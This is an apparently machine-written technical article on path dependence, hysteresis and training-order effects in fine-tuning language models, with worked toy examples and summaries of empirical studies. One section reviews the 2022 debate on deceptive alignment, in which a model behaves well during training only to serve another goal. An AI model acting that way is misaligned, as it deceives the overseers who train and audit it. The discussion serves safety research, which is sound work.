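# Hysteresis and path dependence in sequential fine-tuning of neural networks

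## What hysteresis and path dependence mean for a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. In the basic method, gradient descent, each step works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a short distance downhill:

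w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w is the weights, ∇L is the slope of the loss L, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples (stochastic gradient descent, or SGD), so the slope is noisy. Most optimizers, the programs that carry out the steps, also keep running averages of past slopes. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and can start more training from any of them.

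Large language models go through several rounds of this. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and minimises

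−log σ( β [ r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ] )

where r(y) is the log-probability that the model gives to answer y minus the log-probability that a frozen reference copy gives to it, and σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the standard derivation β sets how tightly training ties the model to the reference copy. In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely.

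*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) describes the usual sequence for reasoning models as SFT, then an optional DPO stage, then RL with rewards that a program can check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, gives practical reasons for that order. SFT comes first because it is cheap and because RL can't work until the model produces valid attempts to grade. DPO establishes taste and safety before RL optimizes hard for task reward. RL comes last because it is the most expensive and fragile stage. These reasons concern cost and prerequisites. They leave open whether the order also affects the finished model, and whether a developer who dislikes the result can undo a stage with no more training than it took to add.

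### Four different claims

Writers on this subject use "path dependence" and "hysteresis" loosely, and it helps to keep four claims apart.

Path dependence, the broadest term, means that the final model depends on how training proceeded, not only on the data and objectives used. Training is path dependent in this sense if two runs that differ only in their random seed produce different models.

Order dependence is a special case of path dependence in which training on A and then B gives a different model from training on B and then A. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) writes it as U_B(U_A(π)) ≠ U_A(U_B(π)), where U_A is the effect of all of stage A on a model π. Some order dependence is nearly unavoidable, since even swapping two single gradient steps generally changes the result (the bracket vector is the leading term of that difference).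 The important questions are how large the difference grows and how long it lasts.

A model has hysteresis if changing its training conditions and then restoring them does not return it to its earlier state, even when it is left to settle after each change.

The last claim is that switching a model between behaviours A and B takes more training in one direction than in the other. This can happen without hysteresis, though people often read it as a sign of hysteresis. Consider a network with a single weight w, where behaviour A has the loss ½aw², with its minimum at w = 0, and behaviour B has the loss ½b(w−1)², with its minimum at w = 1. With small steps, the weight moves from 0 to within a distance ε of 1 in time ln(1/ε)/b, and from 1 to within ε of 0 in time ln(1/ε)/a. If b is four times a, the return to A takes four times as long because A's loss is less steeply curved. The weight still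 always returns to 0, so training on B has no lasting effect.

### Where a network keeps its past

At any point in training, the weights and the optimizer's running averages determine everything that follows, given the future data, learning rates and random numbers. Past training affects later training only through this state, so two runs that share it will continue identically, however different their histories.

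A trained network has "memory" only in the sense that its behaviour alone does not reveal its state. Many settings of a model's billions of weights produce the same benchmark score, so two checkpoints can match on every test a developer runs and still respond differently to the next stage. In RL, history also matters because the model generates the data it then trains on. An earlier stage can therefore change the next stage's training data, as *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* points out.

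### A hysteresis loop with one weight

The smallest example of true hysteresis also needs only one weight. Take the loss

L(w) = (w² − 1)² − hw

where h is a setting that the experimenter controls. At h = 0 the loss has two equally good minima, at w = −1 and w = +1, with a hump of height 1 between them. A positive h tilts the landscape to the right, a negative h to the left.

The weight rests where the slope is zero, so 4w³ − 4w = h. Such a point is a minimum only if the curvature 12w² − 4 is positive, which requires w to be more than 1/√3, or about 0.58, from zero. If h starts at −2, where there is a single minimum, and rises slowly, that minimum drifts to the right and carries the weight with it. When h reaches 8/(3√3), or about 1.54, the minimum reaches w = −0.58, merges with the top of the hump and disappears. The weight then slides to the only remaining minimum, at about 1.15. When h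 falls again, the weight stays in the right-hand minimum until h reaches −1.54, then jumps back to the left-hand one.

| h | w while h rises | w while h falls |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.19 | −1.19 |
| −1 | −1.11 | 0.84 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.84 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

At h = 0 the loss is exactly zero on both branches, so an observer needs the weight's history to know which branch it is on. If h rises from 0 to 1.5 and returns to 0, the weight returns to −1. If h rises to 1.6 and returns to 0, the weight ends at +1, and h must fall to −1.54 before the weight jumps back to the other branch. The loop is symmetric, so the two jumps are equally hard. Hysteresis can therefore occur without a difference in difficulty between the two directions, and the two parabolas had such a difference without hysteresis.

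Two features of real training complicate this account. If h changes quickly, the weight lags behind and traces a loop even where there is only one minimum. To rule this out, one can repeat the sweep more slowly and check that the loop keeps its width. Noisy gradients can also push the weight over the hump before the minimum disappears.

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, found both the trapping and the escape in a small network with no nonlinearities. Their control setting was the strength β of L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. (It has nothing to do with the β of DPO.) In such a network each feature of the data contributes a separate term to the loss,

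½(λ − s)² + (β/2)λ^(2/L)

where s is the strength of the feature in the data, λ is how strongly the network has learned it, and L is the number of layers. With three or more layers and β below a critical value, this term has two minima, one at λ = 0 with the feature unlearned and one with it learned. At β = 0.32 a three-layer network with random initial weights learned both features of its data in about 10 epochs (passes through the data). A network that started from a checkpoint trained under a stronger penalty had learned only one of them, and under the same β = 0.32 it stayed that way for about 5,500 epochs before abruptly acquiring the other. The logarithm of the waiting time rose in proportion to batch size divided by learning rate, as it should if gradient noise carries the network over a barrier. A loop in a noisy system therefore has a lifetime, and whether anyone observes hysteresis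 depends partly on how long they train.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) shows the clearest loop in a language model. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 64 ten-option questions and rewarded each answer for agreeing with the model's other answers. On its own, this reward makes the model put nearly all its probability on one letter. An exploration term with coefficient c pushes the probabilities back towards an even spread. When they raised c slowly over 900 steps, collapsed models left the collapsed state at c = 0.243 in three seeds and 0.240 in the fourth. When they lowered c, models with spread-out answers did not collapse until c had fallen to between 0.103 and 0.119. Between the upper and lower jumps, the outcome depended on the starting state. The upper jump occurred almost exactly where their theory predicts the collapsed branch ends (0.2431), while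 the lower jump occurred at a somewhat higher c than the theoretical limit of 0.0875. The upward and downward sweeps were separate runs from separately prepared starts, so no single model completed the loop.

Not every network has such a loop, so each system needs its own test. *Unsupervised neural-implicit laser absorption tomography for quantitative imaging of unsteady flames* (2025) switched a regularisation weight halfway through training, from a value a hundred times too low or too high to one near the optimum. The networks quickly joined the path of networks trained at the better value throughout.

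### Putting a number on the cost of switching

"Harder to reverse" means little until someone states how they trained, what they counted and when they stopped. Let R be a fixed recipe (dataset, optimizer, learning rate, batch size), let Rⁿ(θ) be the model after n units of that recipe starting from checkpoint θ, and let S_B be a score for behaviour B. The switching cost is

C(θ → B) = the smallest n for which S_B(Rⁿ(θ)) ≥ τ

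where τ is the threshold for success. If the model never gets there, the cost is infinite. The asymmetry ratio compares the two directions:

ρ = C(θ_A → B) / C(θ_B → A)

A ratio of 1 means the two amounts of training are equal. Savings, a related quantity, measures how much less training a behaviour needs when it is trained in again after being trained away.

The value of ρ can depend on the unit used to measure training. Suppose that going from A to B takes 400 updates on 50-token answers, and going back takes 100 updates on 200-token answers, with the same batch size. Then ρ is 4 if measured in updates but 1 if measured in tokens. Thresholds cause a similar problem, because 90% on a politeness test and 90% on an arithmetic test are not equally far from where a model starts. Scores also fluctuate between checkpoints, so the first crossing of τ may be due to chance. In some of their sweeps,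 Hwang and Hwang normally counted a transition only if it held for five evaluations in a row.

### Four ways to run the experiment

A single training sequence cannot establish history effects, because each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) gives this as the reason for comparing five routes: SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or a form of RL, and SFT followed by both in either order. Most of the evidence on history effects comes from four experimental designs.

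One experimental design reverses the order of two training phases and then gives both models the same final phase. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image networks from identical initial weights. One member of each pair learned the handwritten digits 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other learned them in the reverse order. Both then trained on all ten digits in the same batch order. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks had accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of each other, both above 97%. They still disagreed on about 3% of test images, and their internal representations differed measurably. Mutlu does not claim hysteresis in the strict sense, because the experiment never changes a setting and then returns it to its starting value.

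Researchers can also train a behaviour in, train it out and train it in again to measure savings, meaning how much faster the model relearns it. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested this on safe and unsafe answers, among other behaviours, in open models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They started the third stage from checkpoints whose scores had fallen back as close as possible to the original baseline, so a head start in the score could not explain faster relearning. Models trained longer in the first stage relearned faster. Huang and colleagues therefore warn against auditing alignment by behaviour alone.

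A more direct test of hidden state is to give identical further training to two models with different histories and nearly equal scores. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, varied only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining in a model with one billion weights. After the same SFT, a branch that had ended on safety text and one that had ended on web text were within about a point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general capability. The same DPO then reduced refusals of harmful requests by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 points in the safety branch, averaged over three seeds.

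The design closest to the one-weight loop raises a training setting and then lowers it again. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained Mistral-7B with DPO at β = 0.01 for 200 steps, and compared it with the same model trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 at β = 0.01. The second route ended with a lower average score on logic questions over five seeds (−0.12 against +0.29, p = 0.032), where positive values mean that the model favours correct answers. Pollanen interprets a larger β as stronger pressure to fit the preferences, the reverse of the standard interpretation, but this does not affect the comparison of the two routes. A more serious problem is that the second route had twice as many training steps, and without a run of 400 steps at β = 0.01, the extra training could explain the lower score. The logic score also comes from only three questions.

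### What else can look like memory

Besides unequal step counts, an experiment has to rule out other ordinary explanations, the most common of which is recency. A model does best on whatever it saw last, so models trained in opposite orders differ partly because they finished on different things. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained models on preferences for helpful and for harmless answers in both orders. The preference trained first weakened each time, but the margin for harmless answers fell by 23.6% and the margin for helpful ones by 68.8%. Recency predicts both losses, but the large difference between them needs another explanation. Mutlu's common final phase controls directly for recency.

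A low learning rate can make a model seem resistant to change. Many schedules shrink the rate towards zero by the end of a stage, and a second stage that continues at that small rate will change the model slowly. In Hwang and Hwang's experiments at fixed settings, collapsed models at c = 0.18 stayed collapsed for all 300 steps in all three seeds at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁴, most of the questions in the same seeds had recovered by step 300. The result of a fixed-length test therefore depends partly on how far the model could have moved in that time.

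The optimizer also retains history, because its running averages still reflect the previous stage's gradients when a new stage begins. An experimenter who compares only the weights will miss this. Mutlu reset the optimizer before the common phase, so only the weights retained any effect of earlier training. Practitioners do not always do this, so results with and without a reset may apply to different pipelines.

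Seed noise is harder to remove. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) perturbed training runs very slightly and measured the loss barrier between the resulting networks, which is how far the loss rises along the straight line joining their weights. These perturbations produced barriers between image networks fine-tuned from early pretraining checkpoints, but longer pretraining brought the barriers close to zero. A difference between A-then-B and B-then-A therefore means little until it is compared with the difference between two runs of A-then-B with different seeds. Pollanen found that near some values of β, the same recipe gave logic scores of opposite sign in different seeds, so averages over one or two runs are worthless there.

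### The 2022 argument about high and low path dependence

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, took up the question before most of these experiments. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022), a post on the Alignment Forum, described two extremes. Under high path dependence, the circuits (working parts) that form early in training persist and vary from run to run, and one can predict the final model by inspecting the network halfway through training. Under low path dependence, similar runs converge on the same solution, and late training often replaces early circuits.

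They thought it mattered whether early structure persists because much of the safety toolkit depends on it. If early structure persists, developers can check a model's goals while the model is still simple enough to understand, correct them, and expect the correction to hold as the model grows more capable. The drawback is that two laboratories with slightly different procedures might get differently aligned models, and nobody could rely on a simple theoretical rule, such as "training finds the smallest circuit that does the job", to predict the outcome. If early structure does not persist, the advantages and drawbacks are reversed.

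Path dependence mattered most for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other goal. The talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) argued that such a model and a sincerely aligned one look the same throughout training, so the biases of the training process decide which one appears. If path dependence is high, the result depends on the order in which a model acquires its goals and its understanding of what the developers want, whereas if it is low, the result depends on which finished model is simpler. As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger cited fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT that had seen the same data but generalised quite differently. The evidence for low path dependence included grokking, in which a network fits its training data, appears stuck for a long time and then suddenly finds the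 exact solution. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, while the joint post described its authors as "mostly agnostic".

Grokking may be weaker evidence against path dependence than it looked. Ersoy and Wiesner propose that the long plateau is itself a case of hysteresis, in which the network stays trapped until noise dislodges it. On their account, the effects of history eventually disappear, but if training stops during the plateau, history determines the resulting model.

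The 2022 definition also combines two properties: whether a model halfway through training predicts the final one, and whether one run predicts another. The post acknowledges that one can hold without the other, and suggests without proof that they are related. In the one-weight example, every run that raises h slowly from −2 to 0 ends at −1, whatever the seed, and every run that lowers it from 2 ends at +1. Repeating only one of these recipes would give the same result every time and miss the hysteresis. A commenter on the post suggested asking whether particular training processes are path dependent, instead of machine learning as a whole, and treating path dependence as something a developer can choose. The opposite results from the flame-imaging networks and the self-rewarded language model support that suggestion.

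## Why training on A then B differs from B then A

The shortest training sequence whose order can matter is one gradient step on each of two datasets. A short calculation gives a formula for the difference between the two orders, using only the slope and curvature of each dataset's loss. Researchers have used this formula to explain forgetting and to predict which order will work better, often in training runs much longer than two steps. It works better for some of these purposes than for others.

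### Two gradient steps in opposite orders

The gradient g_A is the slope of task A's loss, a list with one number per weight. The Hessian H_A is the curvature of that loss, a square table with a row and a column for every weight. Multiplying H_A by a small change in the weights gives the resulting change in the gradient. Task B has its own gradient g_B and Hessian H_B, and all four are evaluated at the starting weights w₀. The step size η is the learning rate.

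A step on A takes the weights to w₀ − ηg_A. The step on B starts from there, where B's slope is no longer g_B. The weights have moved by −ηg_A, so the slope has changed by about −ηH_B g_A. Subtracting η times the new slope gives

w_AB ≈ w₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

Exchanging A and B gives

w_BA ≈ w₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B

The first three terms are identical, so they cancel in the difference:

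w_AB − w_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The expression in parentheses is the bracket vector, b. The approximation omits terms of order η³, which arise because the curvature changes as the weights move. Halving the learning rate halves the distance the weights travel but cuts the gap between the two training orders to a quarter.

A network with two weights, starting at (0, 0), makes this concrete. Let the losses be

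L_A = ½(w₁ − 1)²  and  L_B = ½(0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂)²

Task A is solved wherever w₁ = 1, and task B wherever 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 0. At the start, g_A = (−1, 0) and g_B = (0, 0), because the starting point already solves B. With η = 0.1, a step on A moves the weights to (0.1, 0). B's gradient at that point is (0.036, 0.048), so a step on B then moves them to (0.0964, −0.0048). In the opposite order, the step on B changes nothing and the step on A moves the weights to (0.1, 0). Subtracting this endpoint from the A-then-B endpoint gives (−0.0036, −0.0048). The formula gives the same difference, since H_B g_A is (−0.36, −0.48), H_A g_B is zero, and η² is 0.01. It is exact here because a quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere.

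The bracket is zero if the two tasks depend on separate weights, since a step on one then leaves the other's slope unchanged. It can be nonzero even if the tasks have the same curvature. For a single weight with losses ½w² for A and ½(w − 1)² for B, the bracket is 1 at every point, so from any start between the two minima, A then B ends η² closer to B's minimum than B then A does. *Commute Your Domains* (Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya, 2025) makes the same point about quadratic losses with many weights. The bracket therefore partly measures recency.

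### Which order is better for a given task

A gap between two sets of weights is neither good nor bad until someone chooses a task to judge it by. Call this target task E. A small movement of the weights changes E's loss by the dot product of g_E with the movement (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results), so

L_E(w_AB) − L_E(w_BA) ≈ η² g_E · (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

If the right-hand side is negative, training on A first gives the lower loss on E. If it is positive, B should come first.

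In the example, let the target be task A. The dot product of (−1, 0) and (−0.36, −0.48) is 0.36, so the formula predicts that A then B will leave A's loss 0.0036 higher than B then A will. The true difference is 0.00325. Most of the error comes from taking the gradient g_E at the starting point, whereas both orders end near (0.1, 0). Using the gradient at w₀ − η(g_A + g_B), the point both orders would reach if the tasks didn't interact, gives 0.00324.

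The choice of point matters more for task B's loss. Its slope is zero at the start, so the first version of the formula predicts no difference. The corrected version predicts that A then B will leave B's loss 0.00036 lower than B then A would, and the true figure is 0.00034. Each task therefore has a lower loss when it is trained last.

Rukhovich and colleagues tested this projection on a small GPT-2 language model that learned English and Russian. From each of four checkpoints, they trained the model for 4,000 steps with extra text in one language, then 4,000 with extra text in the other, and repeated this in the opposite order. The formula correctly predicted the direction of the loss changes at three of the four checkpoints, but its estimates of their size were noisy. The model was generally better at the language that made up more of the training text in the second phase, so simply predicting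 an advantage for the more recent language would have worked about as well. The researchers suggest that the errors came from the Adam optimizer, noisy gradients, and phases far too long for a local approximation.

### Training to convergence, and repeating the cycle

Now suppose that training on each task continues until its loss reaches zero. Training on A moves the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and training on B then moves them to the nearest point that solves B, (0.64, −0.48). In the opposite order, training on B changes nothing, and training on A then moves the weights to (1, 0). The squared error on the first task is 0.13 after A then B, and 0.36 after B then A.

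This difference arises because the starting point already solved B, so the second phase moves the weights only 0.6 units when B comes second but a full unit when A does. B is not more fragile than A, since the two losses have the same curvature and each unit of movement in one task's direction adds 0.6 units of error on the other. Unequal forgetting, as in the earlier case of helpful and harmless preferences, can therefore arise because one stage has to move the weights further.

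In this example, the formula for a single step also gives the gap at convergence. Each task has curvature 1 along its own direction, so one step with η = 1 reaches the minimum. The gap η²b is then (−0.36, −0.48), which is the difference between (0.64, −0.48) and (1, 0). Taking k steps of size η on a task has the same effect as taking one step of size 1 − (1 − η)^k. The gap therefore grows at first with the square of the number of steps, then levels off. After 20 steps per task at η = 0.1, it is 0.46, compared with 0.6 at convergence. Treating the 20 steps as one step of size 2 would give 2.4.

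Repetition can remove the difference altogether. One point, (1, −0.75), solves both tasks, and alternating between them leads there from either order:

| Rounds | Each round A then B | Each round B then A | Distance apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.640, −0.480) | (1, 0) | 0.600 |
| 2 | (0.870, −0.653) | (1, −0.480) | 0.216 |
| 3 | (0.953, −0.715) | (1, −0.653) | 0.078 |

Every round cuts the distance to 36% of its previous value. After successive rounds of A then B, the squared error on A is 0.13, 0.017 and 0.002, so both forgetting and the order effect disappear.

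Jung, Cho and Yun (2025), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, proved a similar result for linear classifiers, which separate two classes of examples with a flat boundary. They trained on each task for a fixed number of gradient steps, choosing tasks repeatedly in a cycle or at random. If a single boundary can classify every task correctly, the classifier's direction converges to that of the widest-margin boundary, as it would if trained on all the data at once, even though each task alone would lead to a different boundary. With a cyclic order, average forgetting also falls to zero as the cycles repeat. When no boundary fits all the tasks, cyclic training converges to the minimum of their combined loss.

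These guarantees depend on the loss having a single valley. They fail for the one-weight loss with two minima, where a first phase that carries the weight over the hump can determine which minimum all later rounds settle into. A deep network could behave like either case, and a standard post-training pipeline runs each stage only once rather than in repeated rounds.

### Predicting the better order in language models

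Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, used the projected bracket to predict which training order would work better and tested the predictions on language models. Each trial used two source datasets and a target. The method computed the bracket at the starting weights, took the target's slope at the corrected point, and chose an order. Sweeney then trained the model in both orders and checked which gave the lower loss on held-out target data.

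The method needs only the products H_B g_A and H_A g_B, and each takes about as much compute as two ordinary gradients. It never builds a full Hessian, which would have a billion rows for a model with a billion weights. For Llama-3.2-1B, a forecast took 0.8 seconds, while training in both orders for 20 steps per dataset took 10.8 seconds.

The SFT trials used Qwen2.5-1.5B and datasets of different kinds of instruction, such as summarization. After one gradient step on each source, the forecast was right in 471 of 480 trials (98.1%), compared with 50% expected by chance. With DPO on preference data from different sources, it was right in 352 of 356 (98.9%). When Sweeney kept the same forecasts but trained for 20 steps per source, accuracy fell to 73.1% for SFT and 72.2% for DPO. In a larger series of trials on Llama-3.2-1B, using ordinary text from sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub, accuracy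 fell from an initial 93.0% to 65.3% after 50 steps per source.

The curvature terms improve accuracy enough to justify computing them. A simpler rule is to train last on the source whose gradient is closer in direction to the target's. In one set of 204 Llama trials, this rule was right 77.5% of the time and the bracket 93.6%. On three other language models, the simpler rule was right 61% to 67% of the time and the bracket 82% to 88%.

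Several conditions limit these results. In most of the language-model tests, Sweeney trained only two groups of weights in the final layer, about 1–2% of the model, and computed the bracket for the same weights. With matching groups in the last eight layers of Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy was 80.9%. Accuracy also depended on the learning rate. In the ordinary-text trials on Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was 56% at a rate of 0.0003 and 84% at 0.003. Sweeney chose the rate for each model from separate pilot trials. The effect of order at one step is also small. At a rate of 0.001, the order changed Llama-3.2-1B's target loss by about 0.0003 on average.

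The same calculation can rank many datasets. Ten datasets have more than three million possible orders, so nobody can try them all. For datasets i and j, the score

g_E · (H_i g_j − H_j g_i)

is positive when i should come before j. Adding up dataset i's scores against all the others shows how early it should come. A Hessian is symmetric, so g_E · H_i g_j equals g_j · H_i g_E. One product H_i g_E per dataset therefore supplies every score, and the cost grows in proportion to the number of datasets instead of the number of pairs or orders.

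With three datasets, where Sweeney could test all six orders, this quick ranking found the best one in 79% of cases. Scoring each complete order raised that to 87.5%. For larger sets, Sweeney compared the ranking with 500 random orders. A ranking of 56 academic subjects beat at least 99% of them with one step per subject, and a ranking of 85 programming languages did equally well with Python as the target. With 30 subjects and five steps each, the ranking beat 89% to 96% of random orders. All of these runs are very short, so they are weak evidence about curricula in which each dataset lasts for thousands of steps.

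### Does the bracket explain forgetting?

Backward error analysis finds a smooth path that passes almost exactly through the points where separate gradient steps land. Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning from a backward error analysis*, applied it to a step on task 1 followed by a step on task 2. The resulting path descends the sum of the two losses plus a term that favours flatter regions, with an additional push of η/2 times the bracket. Dherin conjectured that a non-zero bracket may be linked to catastrophic forgetting.

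That push can carry the weights away from the flat regions that training otherwise tends towards, and flatness appears to help a network retain what it learned on earlier tasks. Dherin expected the bracket to be small for two batches from the same task, whose gradients tend to agree, and large when the data change sharply. This would fit the sudden drop in performance that other researchers had seen at the first updates on a new task. The paper includes no experiments.

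In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) tested the conjecture on small image classifiers. Kwapong split three standard image collections (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs) into two-class tasks. Kwapong measured forgetting as the rise in A's loss during training on B, and the order gap as the difference in A's loss between training on A then B and training on B then A. The two measures ranked the runs almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00, where 1 means the same ranking.

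Kwapong calls this result "close to true by construction", and the two-weight example shows why. A's loss is zero both after training on A alone and after training on B then A, so subtracting either value from A's loss after A then B gives the same number. The near-perfect correlation is therefore not evidence that the bracket causes forgetting. It shows only that any method that predicts one of these two quantities in this setting would also predict the other.

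In a harder test, Kwapong examined whether the bracket could predict forgetting early in training on B, when A's data was no longer available. When training on A ended, Kwapong stored the weights, A's gradient, and the 20 directions in which A's loss curved most. The method then used this summary and B's data to estimate the size of the bracket during steps 5 to 20 of roughly 400 on B. Kwapong compared this estimate with the penalty from elastic weight consolidation (EWC), an established method that measures how far each weight has moved and counts movement more heavily in weights that mattered for the old task.

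The table gives each signal's rank correlation with the forgetting that followed, over 100 runs per cell. Networks lost about 1% of accuracy on average when each task had its own outputs, and 19% to 35% when the tasks shared outputs.

| Data | Slow: bracket | Slow: EWC | Fast: bracket | Fast: EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Clothing | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
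| CIFAR-10, pretrained image features | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.84 |

The stored bracket was better only when forgetting was slow. When forgetting was fast, the weights soon moved far from the point the summary described, and storing up to 100 directions instead of 20 barely helped.

The bracket also failed to predict slow forgetting when the network had only half learned the old task. In a small network that reached 78% accuracy on raw CIFAR-10 images, its correlation with slow forgetting was −0.12. The loss on a half-learned task still has a steep slope. In this network, A's remaining gradient was 94% as large as B's, compared with 4% to 7% for the well-learned tasks in the table. Much of the damage came from moving directly up that slope, an effect the bracket does not measure.

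Even where the bracket predicts forgetting, its success may have little to do with the order of training. At the end of training on a well-learned task A, g_A is close to zero, so the bracket reduces to −H_A g_B, which measures how sharply A's loss curves in the direction that B moves the weights. Kwapong found that this term alone predicted forgetting about as well as the full bracket. The curvature of A's loss along B's gradient would be a simpler explanation for the same data.

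In sequences of five tasks with slow forgetting, the stored bracket still beat EWC on two of the three collections and tied on the third. But on digits and clothing, a direct estimate of the rise in A's loss, computed from the same stored summary, beat both. All of Kwapong's experiments used plain SGD.

### Whether a bracket from one sample predicts another

A dataset's gradient is computed from a sample of its examples, and a useful forecast should hold when the sample changes. In *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) first checked the formula on trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, and then tested whether its forecasts hold across samples. They trained each of the nine models in their main set, which ranged from 82 million to 7 billion weights, on a mixture of five tasks and took measurements around the resulting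 checkpoint. The training used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

They expressed the order effect as a fraction of the distance travelled. To leading order this fraction is ηκ, where

κ = |H_B g_A − H_A g_B| / |g_A + g_B|

and the vertical bars denote a vector's length. In the two-weight example κ is 0.6, so at η = 0.1 the order changes the endpoint by about 6% of the distance moved. On the seven models that passed a check of the curvature calculations, the measured gap was 1.002 times the predicted one at the median, provided that both came from the same batches.

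Order began to matter, meaning the gap reached 10% of the distance travelled, at learning rates from 0.000017 to 0.05, depending on the model and pair of tasks. In 15 of 41 cases, a straight-line approximation still predicted the effect of a single update on the loss at that threshold. A developer could therefore find each update predictable in isolation and still get different results from the two orders. The problem was worse under full fine-tuning of three smaller models, where κ was typically four times as large as under LoRA.

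The preregistered forecasting test used four other models with up to 14 billion weights. The bracket came from 60 examples per task, the updates from another 60, and the measured effects from a third set. The median cosine between the predicted and actual gaps was 0.043, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. It was 0.9987 when the bracket and the updates used the same sample. Predictions of the change in loss were much less accurate than predicting no change.

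The failure is serious, but the overall result was formally invalid. The test's rules set the learning rate from κ and required it to stay within a fixed range. The required rate fell outside that range in 73 of 120 cases, far more than the rules permitted. The poor scores above come from the other 47 cases. In those, the bracket did slightly better than brackets deliberately matched to the wrong pair of tasks, which suggests a weak signal.

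This result conflicts less with Sweeney's than it first appears to, because Sweeney scored only which of two losses was lower, whereas Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tested predictions of the direction of a gap with millions of entries and the size of its effects. Sweeney's pilot runs for DPO also had a cosine of 0.999 between predicted and actual gaps, which suggests that the bracket and the updates were computed on the same batches. If so, the scores of 98% and 99% at one step mostly confirm that the calculus is correct, and the lower scores after 20 steps better indicate how useful the bracket is in practice.

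There is some evidence that brackets are stable across samples. A later paper, *Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026), converted brackets into scores for individual tokens to show which outputs the order of training would affect most. Brackets from separate batches shared at least 82% of their top 20 tokens, while random directions shared less than half. Sweeney also used the bracket to tell apart two models that had each taken one step on both sources, in opposite orders. This worked in 92% of cases across four language models, though the trace faded with further training. Brackets from two samples may therefore have similar main effects on the output even if most of their millions of entries differ, but a direct test of Sweeney's forecasts on fresh batches would be more convincing.

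### Momentum, adaptive optimizers and long runs

The derivation assumes that each step uses only the current gradient. Most language-model training uses AdamW, which keeps a running average of past gradients, called momentum, and scales each weight's step by a running average of its squared gradients. Momentum alone is enough to change the result. Its update is

m ← βm + (1 − β)g,  then  w ← w − ηm

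where m is the running average and β, often 0.9, sets how slowly it fades. If the gradients hardly change, a gradient from step r of a K-step run has contributed 1 − β^(K−r+1) of its full effect by the end. Over two steps with β = 0.9, the first gradient has contributed 19% and the second only 10%. The terms proportional to η no longer cancel, and for small learning rates they outweigh the η² term that contains the bracket.

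In the two-weight example, momentum reverses which order is better for task A. With plain gradient steps, B then A brought w₁ closer to 1. With momentum starting from zero, A then B takes w₁ to 0.019, while B then A takes it only to 0.010. This is because A's gradient acts on both steps when A comes first. Part of the difference is temporary, since the running average would keep applying A's gradient if training continued.

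*Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) confirmed this change in scaling on Pythia-1B, a language model with one billion weights. The order effect grew as the learning rate to the power 1.99 with plain SGD, 1.00 with momentum, and close to 1 with AdamW. At small learning rates, the optimizer's memory can therefore matter more than the interaction between the tasks.

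The forecasts in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* were less accurate as a result. The table shows how often the plain-SGD bracket correctly predicted the better order for Llama-3.2-1B over 1,020 trials.

| Steps per dataset | Trained with SGD | Trained with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.3% | 47.7% |
| 10 | 89.4% | 51.3% |
| 20 | 81.5% | 57.1% |
| 50 | 65.3% | 46.7% |

With AdamW, the forecasts were close to chance. An experimental version that accounted for the optimizer's state reached 59.6% accuracy at ten steps. The high accuracies reported for SGD are therefore not a reliable guide for training with AdamW.

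Optimizer memory also adds noise to ordinary comparisons between datasets. In the optimizer-memory paper, Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on two mixtures of mathematics and code for 512 AdamW steps, with 25 random shuffles of each. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the average difference in loss between the mixtures was 0.0008, while shuffling alone produced a standard deviation of 0.0017. Comparing one shuffle of each mixture would have ranked the mixtures incorrectly 33% of the time.

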